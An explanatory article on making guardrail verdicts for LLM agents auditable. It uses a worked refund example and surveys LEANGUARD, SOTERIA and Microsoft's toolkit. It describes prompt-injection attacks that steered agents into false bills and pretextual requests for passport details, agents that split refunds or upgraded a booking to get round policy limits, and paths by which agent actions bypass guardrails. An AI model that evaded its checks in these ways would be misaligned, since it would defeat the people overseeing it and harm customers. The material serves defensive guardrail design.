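# Auditable guardrail verdicts for LLM agents

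## What a guardrail verdict is and what it takes to audit one

A guardrail for an LLM agent is a check, outside the agent's own reasoning, that decides whether an action the agent proposes may go ahead. A verdict is its decision to allow one proposed action, deny it, or refer it to a person. Companies put guardrails in front of agents that issue refunds, send email or run commands because these actions have effects outside the agent that often can't be undone. The guardrail needs to get the verdict right at the time, but someone who was not there may also have to explain it later, when a customer disputes a refusal or an auditor asks why the agent issued a refund. Whether that person can check the verdict depends on how the guardrail reached it and what record survives.

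### From model output to action

A large language model (LLM) only produces text, and it stops when its reply is finished. It cannot take an action such as issuing a refund by itself. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes the loop that turns an LLM into an agent. Software passes a prompt to the model, carries out the action specified in the model's output, feeds back the result and repeats the process. The harness is the software layer that runs this loop. It holds the memory, provides the tools and usually writes the log.

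A tool is a function that the harness makes available to the model, such as "issue refund". A tool call is the model's structured request to use a tool, with the tool's name and arguments, such as the order and the refund amount. The call is only text until the harness executes it, and a guardrail checks it before that happens.

Gertler and colleagues place mandatory checks outside the model's discretion and class instructions in the prompt as context that the model sees. A line in the prompt that forbids large refunds without approval is therefore not a guardrail. A sandbox is not a guardrail either, because it only limits the files and networks a process can reach. An agent sandboxed so that it can reach only the refund system can still pay out the wrong amount.

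The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes three times when a system can check an agent's actions. It can check a whole plan before any of it runs, which allows rejection before anything irreversible happens but requires a complete plan, and an agent that improvises does not have one. It can check each action just before execution, which works for agents that improvise but cannot cover actions the agent has not yet thought of. It can also analyse the full trace after the task, which helps auditors but is too late to prevent any action. A guardrail issues its verdicts at runtime, one per proposed action, and auditors later work from whatever records the runtime left.

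OpenAI's developer guide, *Guardrails and human review*, describes checks on the user's input, the final output and individual tool calls, plus a pause for human approval. In its example, when a support agent tries to cancel an order, the run stops, records that an approval is pending, and resumes from the same state once someone approves or rejects the cancellation. Input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks only for the agent that writes the final answer, so a workflow with several agents can have both kinds of check and still leave a tool call in between, such as a refund, unchecked. The guide recommends putting the check next to the tool that creates the side effect.

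A guardrail can judge only the actions that pass through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can reach the outside world, and eight designs for where to put the control. A gateway in front of the tool servers checks the calls that travel through it, but the harness can also open a file directly or start a background process that outlives the call. By their analysis, five of the 15 paths bypass every design outside the operating system's kernel. Their test workload exercised only four paths, including one of those five, so most of the analysis is derived and not yet measured. It still matters for auditing, because a refund that goes out by an unguarded path has no verdict to audit.

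### A refund of 140 euros

A customer-service agent is handling a complaint about a faulty product. The customer paid 200 euros for the order and the shop has already refunded 50. The agent now proposes to refund another 140. Version 3 of the shop's refund policy has four clauses:

1. The order belongs to the signed-in customer.
2. Refunds never exceed the amount paid.
3. Above 100 euros, a supervisor must approve that order and that amount.
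4. The customer's account of the fault must be plausible.

Suppose that the order does belong to the signed-in customer. A supervisor has approved a refund on it, but for 120 euros.

Clause 2 holds because 50 + 140 = 190, which is less than 200. Clause 3 fails because 140 is above the threshold and the approval covers only 120. The guardrail should therefore deny the call, however convincing the customer is. A refund of 120 would have passed the first three clauses, for a total of 170. Comparing database fields can't settle clause 4, so either a person or a model judge has to read the customer's story. A model judge is a language model that reads the action and its context and returns a verdict.

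The 20-euro mismatch in the refund case is an authorization failure, because the approval covered a different action. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, ran a guardrail in front of agents on τ²-bench, a benchmark of retail, airline and telecom customer service. The guardrail stopped 1,702 calls, most often for authorization failures (572 calls). Most of these were cruder than the refund case. In 338 the customer had never confirmed the change, and in 268 the agent was acting on something the customer did not own, with some overlap. An approval that covers a different action is the kind of authorization failure that a careless reader of the log would miss.

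### Five words that people run together

Executable means that code computes the verdict. Code can check the first three clauses by comparing two customer numbers, adding two amounts, and comparing the approval with the request. Sankar and colleagues write such rules in Lean, a programming language that can also be used to prove theorems about the program. The same inputs always give the same verdict. The inputs need as much care as the rule. Their guardrail takes its facts from a snapshot of the backend database and treats the agent's call as untrusted data, so an agent cannot get past clause 3 by claiming that the supervisor agreed.

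A verdict is verifiable if another party can check it. Executable code does not guarantee this, because an outsider cannot rerun the check if the shop keeps its rules private or has since overwritten the order's balance. A supervisor's digitally signed approval is verifiable even though no code computed it. Verification may also cover only part of the system. Sankar and colleagues prove that their evaluator agrees with the formal meaning of the policy, but that proof does not cover the shop's database. The protection they claim holds only if the facts faithfully reflect the environment and every consequential call goes through the guardrail.

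An explainable verdict comes with a reason, such as "the approval covers 120 euros, not 140". In *LEANGUARD*, a denial can carry both the identifiers of the failed rules, which the policy determines, and a hint in ordinary language, which nobody has verified. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, distinguish explanations from audits, though people often treat an explanation as an audit. They define auditability as the capacity for systematic, independent evaluation against predefined standards, whether or not the system is explainable, and they regard explanations as helpful to the auditor.

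A single verdict is auditable if the evidence needed to check it survives. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) call for a chronological, tamper-evident ledger that links technical events with approvals, so that an organization can reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorized it. Logging more events does not replace that link. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it. For example, a log might show that the supervisor's message influenced the agent, which read it one second before proposing the refund. But nobody can tell whether the message supports 140 euros unless the log also contains the approved amount.

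In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) treat accountability as the goal, which means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied and assign responsibility for violations. Auditability is the property of the system that makes this possible, and auditing is the process of reconstructing what happened from the evidence. Computer security also has formal versions of these ideas. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing multi-agent systems, credits Küsters, Truderung and Vogt with defining accountability through the verdicts of a judge and relating it to verifiability. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, treats legal responsibility as a separate judgement that an audit of the records does not make. That seems right, because an auditor can establish that a guardrail let through 140 euros on an approval for 120 and still not know who should bear the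 loss.

The five words don't describe successive levels, because a guardrail can satisfy one without satisfying another. If it uses executable rules but no record survives, there is nothing to audit. A model judge's verdict can be audited quite well when the record is complete, even if the same model might answer differently tomorrow.

### What an auditor has to establish

Nian and colleagues start from the finding that an auditor should be able to hand over at the end, and ask what has to be in it. They call this finding a verdict as well. It is the auditor's verdict on what the system did, reached afterwards, and not the guardrail's decision. They write it as a tuple:

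V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν ("nu") is whether it complied with a stated policy, r is the responsible party or chain of parties, and σ ("sigma") is the integrity of the evidence. Each part depends on one dimension of auditability. When a guardrail is audited, the action is its verdict.

| Part | Dimension | The auditor's question | For the denied refund |
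|---|---|---|---|
| s | Action recoverability | What happened? | The agent proposed 140 euros on this order and the guardrail denied it |
| c | Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | An earlier refund of 50, an approval for 120, any previous attempts |
| ν | Policy checkability | Can compliance be decided, and which way? | Version 3, clause 3 requires the denial |
| r | Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The chain from customer to agent to refund tool, and the supervisor who approved 120 |
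| σ | Evidence integrity | Can the evidence be trusted? | Whether anybody could have altered the entry since |

The measures for each dimension are more useful than the labels. Actions have two measures, the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record and the share of necessary fields that survive for each recorded action. A log that has a line "refund tool called" for every refund, with no amounts, scores 100% on the first and close to zero on the second. For context, one measure counts the phases (retries, approvals, handoffs) that the record covers, and another adds up how much of the run is missing, because one lost phase can be a single step or a thousand. Compliance is rated comply, violate or undecidable, where undecidable means the record lacks a field the policy needs. Responsibility is the share of actions that the auditor can trace all the way back to whoever started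 them. Integrity has a four-level scale from no protection to digital signatures. Hash chains, which make later edits detectable, are one level below the top.

A run counts as auditable when seven of these measures meet thresholds chosen for the deployment. Nian and colleagues give no empirical guidance on where to set those thresholds, so two companies can both call their agents auditable while using very different ones.

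Recording this much can add little delay. Nian and colleagues report on their group's guardrail, Aegis, which allows, blocks or holds each tool call for a human reviewer. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call and directly supported four of the five dimensions. It supported responsibility only partially, because the record captured the component that made the call but not the full chain of delegation above it. The group produced this evidence itself and has not yet measured all five dimensions in one audit of a deployed system.

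A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors, also lists auditability among ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. Developers are expected to log tool calls, parameters and outcomes, and deployers are expected to protect those logs against tampering.

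### Are there really five?

Nian and colleagues claim that all five dimensions on their list are necessary, and that any sixth either reduces to one of the five or is a constraint on the audit's design.

Their argument for necessity is that each dimension can fail while the others hold. That is true, but the conclusion also depends on having put five parts into the tuple. A customer who disputes the denial wants to know whether version 3 required it. Answering that question doesn't require filling in r, because responsibility is necessary for accountability but not for checking whether a verdict was correct.

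An auditor also needs context, such as earlier denials. The approval is a field that the policy check needs anyway, because clause 3 refers to it. Suppose that after the denial the agent proposes refunds of 90 euros and then 50. Neither is above 100, so neither needs a supervisor, and the total refunded comes to 190, still under the 200 paid. If the customer's story is plausible, every action complies with version 3, and the customer now has the 140 euros that the guardrail refused. An auditor who checks the refunds one at a time, without seeing the earlier denial, would miss that the policy lets an agent avoid the approval requirement by splitting a refund. Nian and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a policy check blocked an email that was later sent after a rewrite and a human approval.

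The second claim is weaker, because the candidates that Nian and colleagues consider are easy to dismiss. They already measure timeliness as the delay before a violation can be determined, they fold interpretability largely into the quality of the recorded fields, and privacy limits what one may collect. Independence and access are harder to dismiss.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades independence by who does the auditing, on what underlying system, and from what evidence. Under the paper's model, an internal audit that runs on the audited agent's own model family and relies on the provider's logs finds nothing in the worst case. Independence has no obvious place in the tuple. The integrity scale does not capture it, because a harness that signs a false entry still gets the top mark. The share of actions recorded does not capture it either, because the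 denominator is every relevant action in the run, and an auditor who holds only the log does not know that number. To find it, the auditor needs a second writer, a party outside the harness that keeps its own record.

Zhao, who is also an author of *Auditable Agents*, effectively concedes the point in the follow-up. The follow-up adds three conditions: an independent record of the actions, an authorization bound to each action's arguments, and a test of completeness separate from integrity. In its hypothetical example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. An agent sends an attachment to a press address after the user confirms in the chat window, but the authorization server, whose log is complete for the period, has no grant covering the message. The user's confirmation therefore doesn't count as approval, just as an approval for a 120-euro refund doesn't cover a refund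 of 140 euros.

Zhao presents each of these conditions as deepening one of the original dimensions. That is defensible, but it also shows that the dimensions are so broad that the list will rarely need a sixth.

Access is the better candidate. *AuditMAI* (2024) defines auditability as the auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant material for answering concrete questions. A shop with flawless signed records that it refuses to show anyone could pass all seven thresholds, yet no outsider could check a single refund. Nian and colleagues say in their verbal definition that an auditable system "exposes" its evidence, but none of the seven measures covers this. Treating access as a design constraint, like privacy, does not help much, because privacy only limits how good an audit can be, while no audit is possible without access. Zhao's definition of an auditable claim does require records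 "obtainable from named writers", though Zhao oddly classifies the definition under policy checkability.

Despite these problems, the framework's five questions remain a good checklist for someone facing a disputed refund, provided that person also asks who wrote the records and who may read them. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof of completeness.

The more pressing limit for the refund policy is that the framework covers only structural policies, meaning rules that a machine can check against recorded fields. This includes clauses 1 to 3 but not clause 4, and Nian and colleagues leave rules like clause 4 as an open problem. Even with the customer's message, the model judge's answer and a valid signature on both, an auditor will still have to decide whether the customer's story was plausible.

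## Verdicts computed by fixed executable rules

A shop can write clauses 1 to 3 of its refund policy as executable rules. An auditor who has those rules and the recorded inputs can replay a verdict months later by recomputing it and checking whether the decision is the same.

Without a guardrail, the policy is only text in the prompt. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes customer-service benchmarks in which some tools execute any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids. An agent that cancels a non-refundable reservation gets a normal success message, and nothing in the run shows that it broke a rule.

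### One decision, step by step

LEANGUARD, the guardrail that Sankar and colleagues wrote in Lean, handles each call in five steps:

1. The host software intercepts the model's tool call before it reaches the tool. The model never writes rules or approval records.
2. An adapter, which is code specific to the business, takes a snapshot of the database, validates the call's arguments and derives the facts that the rules need.
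3. The compiled rules run on the call, the facts and the history of earlier events, and return allow or deny.
4. After an allow, the runtime first records a "dispatch reservation" and then calls the tool. After a deny, the tool never runs.
5. The runtime records the outcome as successful, failed or unknown.

The reservation in step 4 matters when an operation's outcome is unknown. Suppose the guardrail allows a refund of 120 euros, but the payment provider times out before confirming whether the money was sent. If the history contained only confirmed successes, a retry would look like a first attempt and the shop might pay twice. LEANGUARD counts a single-use operation as used as soon as it is dispatched, and an unknown outcome does not trigger an automatic retry.

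Similarly, when an action needs the customer's consent, the host ties the confirmation to the exact action, its arguments, the details on the customer's screen and a digest of the relevant database state. The confirmation works once, for that action only. A shop could restrict a supervisor's approval in the same way, so that one approval for 120 euros could not authorize two refunds.

*NOMOS* (2026) describes a similar gate that also ignores the model's claims but accepts facts from the user's messages as well as from tool results. A user's message is reasonable evidence of the user's own consent ("yes, go ahead") but much weaker evidence of someone else's ("the supervisor already approved this").

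### The admission formula, and the refund by hand

LEANGUARD policies contain three kinds of rules. A permit marks an action as belonging to an authorized class, a requirement adds a condition that must also hold, and a forbid blocks the action outright. The decision D on a context c (the call, the facts and the history) combines the rules that apply to that call:

D(c) = allow ⇔ (p₁(c) ∨ p₂(c) ∨ …) ∧ (r₁(c) ∧ r₂(c) ∧ …) ∧ (¬f₁(c) ∧ ¬f₂(c) ∧ …) ∧ ErrorFree(c)

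LEANGUARD allows a tool call only if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no forbid applies, and evaluation produces no errors. If nobody has written a permit for a tool, LEANGUARD denies calls to it by default. It also denies any call that fails a requirement, even if a broad permit covers that call.

The refund policy fits this form with one permit and three requirements. Clause 4, on whether the customer's story is plausible, stays outside it.

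| Part of the formula | Test | Refund of 140 euros | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | The agent may use the refund tool | It may | Holds |
| Requirement, clause 1 | Order's owner = signed-in customer | Same customer | Holds |
| Requirement, clause 2 | Amount ≤ paid − already refunded | 140 ≤ 200 − 50 = 150 | Holds |
| Requirement, clause 3 | If amount > 100, an approval exists for this order and this amount | 140 > 100, and the approval is for 120 | Fails |
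| Forbids | None in this policy | – | Nothing blocks |
| Errors | Every value is present and well formed | All present | None |

Clause 3 is false, so the whole conjunction is false and the verdict is deny.

The same table gives the verdict for any other amount. A refund of 100 passes without approval. A refund of 110 fails because clause 3 requires an approval of exactly that amount and the supervisor approved 120, even though a supervisor who approved 120 would probably accept 110. To allow such refunds, the shop has to change "this amount" to "at least this amount" and publish version 4.

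### If the approval record is missing

If the lookup works and finds no approval, clause 3 is false and the guardrail denies the refund as before. But clause 3 has no truth value if the lookup times out or returns an approval with no amount. LEANGUARD treats this as an evaluation error, which is different from false, and the last part of the formula makes the guardrail fail closed, meaning that it denies the call when evaluation fails.

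The distinction matters when a rule contains a negation. A programmer might reverse clause 3 so that it blocks the refund if the approved amount is lower than the requested amount. In JavaScript, comparing an undefined amount with 140 gives false, so the block would not apply and the refund would go out without approval. Under LEANGUARD's rule, missing evidence can't lead to permission in this way.

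The customer gets the same refusal either way, but a false clause 3 means that nobody approved the refund, while an error means only that the guardrail could not determine whether anyone had. LEANGUARD's decision record lists failed requirements and evaluation errors separately, so an auditor can tell which one caused the refusal.

Failing closed can block calls that have not failed any policy rule. Of the 1,702 calls that LEANGUARD stopped on τ²-bench, 72 were stopped by adapter faults over the precision of prices. A rule's wording can also make a fault block more calls. If clause 3 applies only above 100 euros, a broken approval database does not affect a refund of 90 euros. If the clause instead reads "at most 100 euros, or approved", the failed lookup could count as an error and block that refund too.

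*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) also uses a fail-closed design, which it describes as putting safety ahead of availability. Its field testing suggests that if the policies are too narrow, developers turn the protection off entirely, leaving no verdicts to audit.

### Rules about earlier events

LEANGUARD has three operators for rules that depend on what happened before the call. PREVIOUS is true if a property held at the preceding relevant event. ONCE is true if a matching event occurred at some earlier point. SINCE is true if a condition has held continuously since an earlier event, for example if the customer has stayed signed in since proving their identity. Rule writers can limit each operator to a time window, and to events that concern the same customer, conversation or resource. For example, they can require that the agent has read the order in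 question, so that reading a different order doesn't satisfy the rule.

These operators can also close the gap in the refund policy that lets an agent avoid the approval threshold by refunding 90 euros and then 50. A new version of clause 3 could require approval for refunds above 100 euros, or whenever the agent has ONCE refunded money on the same order in the last 24 hours. If the original refund of 50 euros is a week old, the agent could still refund the 90 euros without approval, but the next 50 would need a supervisor's approval. Someone has to notice the gap first, because the evaluator correctly applies version 3 as written, including the gap.

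### What the soundness theorem assumes

Sankar and colleagues prove that LEANGUARD's evaluator matches the formal meaning of the policy, which protects against bugs in the evaluator. They define that meaning separately, in a Lean library for temporal logic, and the proof covers every possible history. Their soundness theorem states that if LEANGUARD returns allow, the call satisfies the formal meaning of the admission formula. Lean checks the proofs once, when the policy is built, so customers don't have to wait for proof checking. A script also rejects any theorem that relies on "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

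The shop still depends on faithful facts and on a guardrail that no consequential call bypasses. If the approval table contains 140 by mistake, the refund goes out and the theorem remains true. The protection also rests on two further assumptions:

- The rules express what the policy's authors meant. Sankar and colleagues drafted theirs with a language model and corrected them by hand, and the proofs do not catch errors from that step.
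- The consent records are right. The theorem covers whether an unused confirmation exists, but not how software turned a conversation into that confirmation.

*ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a guardrail with rules in a different logic language, notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness." It presents its rules as an executable statement of the policy, not as proof that the policy is complete. Replay doesn't detect a wrong rule either, because the rule gives the same wrong verdict every time.

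### How LEANGUARD did on customer-service tasks

Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules, in 583 lines of Lean, for the retail, airline and telecom parts of τ²-bench. They ran 278 tasks with each of five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, with a language model playing the customer. Each model attempted each task once without a guardrail, once with LEANGUARD and a bare denial (the agent learns only that the call did not run), and once with LEANGUARD and feedback that gives the failed rule and a hint.

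| | No guardrail | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that took effect | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks solved | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Retail tasks solved | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Calls stopped | – | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | – | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |
| Episodes that a model judge flagged | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The 33 forbidden calls occurred in 28 of the 1,390 unguarded episodes (2%). Most of them broke a rule about order, such as acting before identifying the customer, or a rule about the current state. Sankar and colleagues found these calls by running the unguarded episodes through LEANGUARD's rules afterwards. The true number could be much higher, because that method cannot detect missing consent, the most common authorization failure in the guarded runs.

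The zero in the guarded runs holds by construction, as Sankar and colleagues say, because a program that executes only admitted calls can't execute a denied one. They also compared LEANGUARD with two other guardrails, ToolSafe and Progent. Forbidden calls took effect in 1.6% of episodes under ToolSafe and 2.6% under Progent, neither significantly different from 2%. But they counted violations with LEANGUARD's own rules, so LEANGUARD could not fail the test.

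Task success is the more informative measure because it could have risen or fallen. The drop with a bare denial is statistically significant (p = 0.007), but the drop with feedback is not (p = 0.21). Even with feedback, success fell by 7.9 points in retail, while it improved by about 2.5 points each in airline and telecom. Retail success also fell in a repeat with one model and four random seeds, from 86.9% to 75.0%. Some of the retail drop may come from a rule on modifying orders that is stricter than the benchmark's own policy and was involved in 158 of the stopped calls.

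Feedback helped mainly because agents repeated denied calls less often. They made the same call and were denied again after 30% of bare denials, compared with 22% of denials with feedback. Even with feedback, agents recovered only 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5% without it. In many of the other cases there was nothing to recover, because the policy ruled the action out or the agent had already done it.

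Lean can also search for a correction by trying small edits to a denied call. It returns an edit only with a proof that the policy allows the edited call. For the refund of 140 euros, it could propose 120 if the shop accepts that a smaller amount still serves the customer's request. The search repaired 88 of 252 calls denied for a wrong argument value, in a median of 2 milliseconds each. Most repairs redirected a refund to the original payment method. The search ran only after the episodes had ended, so it is not yet known whether agents would do better with it.

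The replay is the most useful result for auditing. Sankar and colleagues fed the journals of the guarded episodes back into Lean and reproduced all 7,720 admission decisions, including 1,613 policy denials, each of which Lean checked as a theorem. The journals therefore contained everything the verdicts depended on, and the evaluator gave the same results both times. The replay does not test whether the facts in the journals were correct, so if a snapshot had contained the wrong balance, the replay would have reproduced the same wrong verdict.

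### The 88 episodes that a model judge still flagged

Sankar and colleagues also had a language model judge read each episode and flag executed calls that broke the benchmark's written policy. This can catch violations of requirements that nobody turned into Lean rules. When feedback was on, the judge flagged 97 calls in 88 episodes, and LEANGUARD had admitted all of them.

In 60 of the 97 calls, the Lean policy had a relevant rule and the judge disagreed with the result. Some of these disagreements were clear errors by the judge. It objected to 18 activations of phone roaming because it could not see the record that the customer was abroad. Another 34 calls involved behaviour that no Lean rule covered, such as handing the customer to a human agent too early. The remaining three calls only read data.

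The largest group, at 38 calls, is harder to dismiss. In these calls LEANGUARD had a valid confirmation on record, but the judge read the conversation and thought the customer had not agreed. The experiments used a separate language model in place of a real confirmation screen. It read the dialogue and decided whether the customer had confirmed. The audit found a few cases where that model was wrong, including an approval that left out the customer's limit on what they would pay. The rule was deterministic, but its input came from a language model, and neither the proof nor the replay could show that the input was wrong.

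The judge is a weak reference too. It was the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was also one of the agents under test, so it graded some of its own work.

### How it did under attack

DTap is a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that steers the agent into harmful actions. In a direct attack, the agent receives the text as an instruction, and in an indirect attack, it reads the text in a tool's output. In Sankar and colleagues' tests on seven kinds of application, LEANGUARD with feedback reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. The success rate on benign tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

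Both changes come largely from the set-up. The agent had permission to read the customer's records and public data but not to change anything, so any attack or benign task that needed a write had to fail. The agents completed no benign tasks in travel, finance or legal work. They solved 1,918 benign cases without the guardrail but failed them with it. In 94% of these cases, the first problem was a refused patient registration or a write that nobody had authorized.

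Telecom gives the cleanest comparison because its benign tasks rarely need writes. Benign success there stayed at 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. But the session allowed no writes, so this result does not show how well the rules separate good writes from bad ones. The rates also exclude episodes that the benchmark could not score, about 10% without the guardrail and 14% with it.

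LEANGUARD stopped 5,792 calls under its fail-closed rule because it could not determine what they would do. Almost half were general shell commands, and 835 were market orders for shares with no price attached. A shell command can do nearly anything, so a rule about its effects is hard to apply.

Some attacks succeed without a forbidden call. LEANGUARD admitted no call that changed any data in the 289 attacks that succeeded despite it, and in 158 of them it admitted no call at all. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a wrong bill amount, a request for passport details under a false pretext, or a manipulated diagnosis. On customer-service and travel attacks that the benchmark judges only by the reply, the success rate fell only from 41.0% to 30.2%. Similarly, after a correct denial, the refund agent could still tell the customer that 140 euros are on the way, and the verdict record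 would show no error.

### Checking a whole plan before the first call

LEANGUARD checks one call at a time, whereas *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) verifies the agent's whole plan before any tool runs. The agent writes the plan as a small program with branches. Dafny, an automated program verifier, then checks that each call meets its tool's preconditions, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy.

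In one example, a customer wants to cancel a flight reservation. The plan looks up the booking, checks that it is less than 24 hours old, and cancels it. The policy also requires the agent to confirm first that the customer has not flown any part of the trip. The verifier lists the calls that each path would make, and the policy becomes a condition on those lists: every cancellation must come after a passing flown-status check on the same reservation. This plan has no flown-status check, so verification fails and the planner has to try again.

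This approach can handle duties that follow an action. A check before a refund can require an earlier approval, but it can't ensure that the agent later sends the customer a receipt. He et al. verify that such follow-ups occur on every path that completes the task, and check again at the end of the run.

He and colleagues tested 207 tasks from three benchmarks with four models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Every run complied with all their specifications, while the best alternative did so on 93% of tasks. However, they corrected some specifications and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the 100% measures compliance with a list they revised after seeing what the agents did.

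Verifying the plan did not achieve this by itself. On airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, agents with an unverified plan committed 13 violations. Adding verification reduced the count to 10, and adding reusable sub-plans left it at 12. The count reached zero only with a runtime monitor that checks each call, much as LEANGUARD does. Verification was not enough because the agent can depart from its plan, and not every plan passes verification in full. The verified plan shows an auditor what the agent was supposed to do, but the auditor still needs a verdict for each call to know what the guardrail let through.

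The plan mainly helped the agent complete tasks. With Opus 4.6, success on airline tasks rose to 88%, compared with 56% for the best alternative. The advantage was less certain with GPT-5.4-mini. Over five runs with fewer planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, a rule-based runtime monitor, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Planning also adds cost. An airline task with GPT-5.4-mini cost 12.5 cents with Soteria and 3.1 cents without any guardrail.

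One of the unguarded runs has the same problem as the split refund. The policy allows cancellation of business-class bookings, so the agent upgraded an economy booking to business class and then cancelled it. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit. But their cancellation rule accepts any earlier lookup that shows business class, so an agent that upgraded the booking, looked it up again and completed the flown-status check would apparently satisfy it.

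### An investment order as a set of exact tests

Executable rules do not need a theorem prover. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz, 2026) uses a hand-written contract to check whether a customer could sensibly carry out advice on buying shares, before anyone assesses whether the advice will make money. Each check is an exact test, such as whether the orders stay within the available cash or whether every fact the advisor cites appears in a fixed list.

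The fee rule shows how this works. The broker charges 2.50 dollars for each started 1,000 dollars of an order. A customer has 900 dollars, and the advisor suggests two orders of 450. The contract compares the number of fee units:

⌈450/1000⌉ + ⌈450/1000⌉ = 2 > 1 = ⌈900/1000⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. Two orders cost 5 dollars and one order costs 2.50, so the recommendation fails with the label "fee-worsening split". If the fee may take at most 1% of an order, the minimum order is 2.50 / 0.01 = 250 dollars. Counting whole fee units also prevents tiny rounding differences from changing a verdict, the kind of problem behind LEANGUARD's 72 price faults.

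Barbieri and colleagues freeze the inputs of each scenario so that anyone can recompute the verdict later. They use this to show that agreement with a reference portfolio is a poor substitute for checking the advice. In 120 scenarios, an artificial advisor they designed to split orders matched the reference picks 94% of the time but gave valid advice in only 58% of runs. This shows that advice can match the reference picks and still be invalid, but not how often that happens in real advice.

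Barbieri and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 24 scenarios with awkward amounts of cash. With a bare prompt, 60% and 53% of their runs were valid, respectively. Explaining the rules in prose barely changed this (58% and 57%), but supplying the finished fee arithmetic raised validity to 100% and 99%. The paper concludes that the models fail at computation, not judgement. That fits GPT-5.5, whose invalid runs all broke the fee rules. Opus 4.8 mostly failed by giving no amounts, and may have withheld them because it had not been given the fee. The results for both models support doing this kind of arithmetic in code.

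### Why Microsoft keeps models out of the decision

Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit checks agents' actions before they run. Microsoft's design note *ADR 0004* (26 March 2026) rules out using a language model for the toolkit's allow-or-deny decisions. Policies must be declarative rules, either in plain configuration files or in policy languages such as Rego and Cedar.

The note argues that decisions must not depend on "model mood, prompt quality, or external inference availability", because engineers must be able to test the control layer, auditors must be able to audit it, and it has to stay safe when something fails. Microsoft adds that guardrails based on language models take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, while its rules take less than one, so checking every action adds little delay.

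The speed argument has some independent support. *NOMOS* reports that its gate decides in microseconds. In the same tests, a language model that read the whole dialogue before each state-changing call made simulations take 74% longer on average. Availability is at least as important as speed. If the guardrail needs a model from an outside provider and that provider goes down, a fail-closed system stops every agent in the company. Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records* include a separate decision to fail closed on evaluation errors, so the toolkit would face this problem if it relied on such a model.

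Microsoft acknowledges that fixed rules can't do nuanced reasoning about open text. That reasoning has to happen elsewhere, for example when people draft the policies or review what a rule would have blocked in a trial run. The shop would have to change clause 4 of its refund policy, either by sending such refunds to a person or by replacing "plausible" with something that code can test, such as a photo on file.

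A later extension of the toolkit, Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, standardizes the inputs that reach the rules, and these can include evidence from classifiers. A rule could then deny a refund whenever a classifier scores the customer's story below some threshold. An auditor could replay that rule exactly from the recorded score, but the replay would not show whether the classifier was right about the customer.

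## Turning written policy into executable rules

A guardrail can run its code correctly and still give the wrong verdict, because the code may not match the written policy. The customer, the supervisor and the auditor read the text of version 3, but the guardrail runs code translated from it. Sankar and colleagues, for example, had to correct LEANGUARD's model-drafted rules by hand.

### Four translation errors

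Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, name three mistakes that a language model can make when it turns a policy into rules. It can omit a clause, add a rule that the text does not support, or misrepresent a condition. The text itself can also be ambiguous, so that the code follows a reading its authors did not intend. Each of these can happen to the refund policy, on the order for which the customer paid 200 euros and has already received 50 back:

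| Error | What the code does | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped clause | It has no rule for clause 2 | Allows two refunds of 90 euros, for a total of 230 |
| Invented rule | It refuses refunds after 30 days | Denies 80 euros on a five-week-old order |
| Misread condition | It compares only the new refund with the amount paid | Allows 160 euros with a supervisor's approval, for a total of 210 |
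| Ambiguous source | It applies the 100-euro threshold to the order's total, but the shop meant each refund | Denies 60 euros without approval, because 50 + 60 = 110 |

Errors that deny too much are easier to find than errors that pay too much. A customer who is refused under the 30-day rule will complain, and whoever looks into it will find no such clause in version 3, but a customer who receives 230 euros for a 200-euro order has little reason to complain. Clause 3 is ambiguous, so the shop has to decide what it meant and write that into version 4 before anyone can say whether the code is right.

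### GuardAgent writes new code for every action

Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GuardAgent*, describe an early guardrail in which a language model writes the checking code at the moment of the action. The operator supplies the rules in ordinary language and a description of the agent's logs. GuardAgent then handles each action in four steps:

1. It retrieves the most similar past cases from a memory, to use as examples.
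2. The model writes a plan. The plan picks out the rules' key terms, the parts that concern the user's request and the agent's output, and how to compare them.
3. The model turns the plan into Python code, which calls functions from a toolbox that people wrote in advance.
4. Python runs the code, which returns allow or deny with reasons. If the code crashes, the model gets up to three attempts to repair it.

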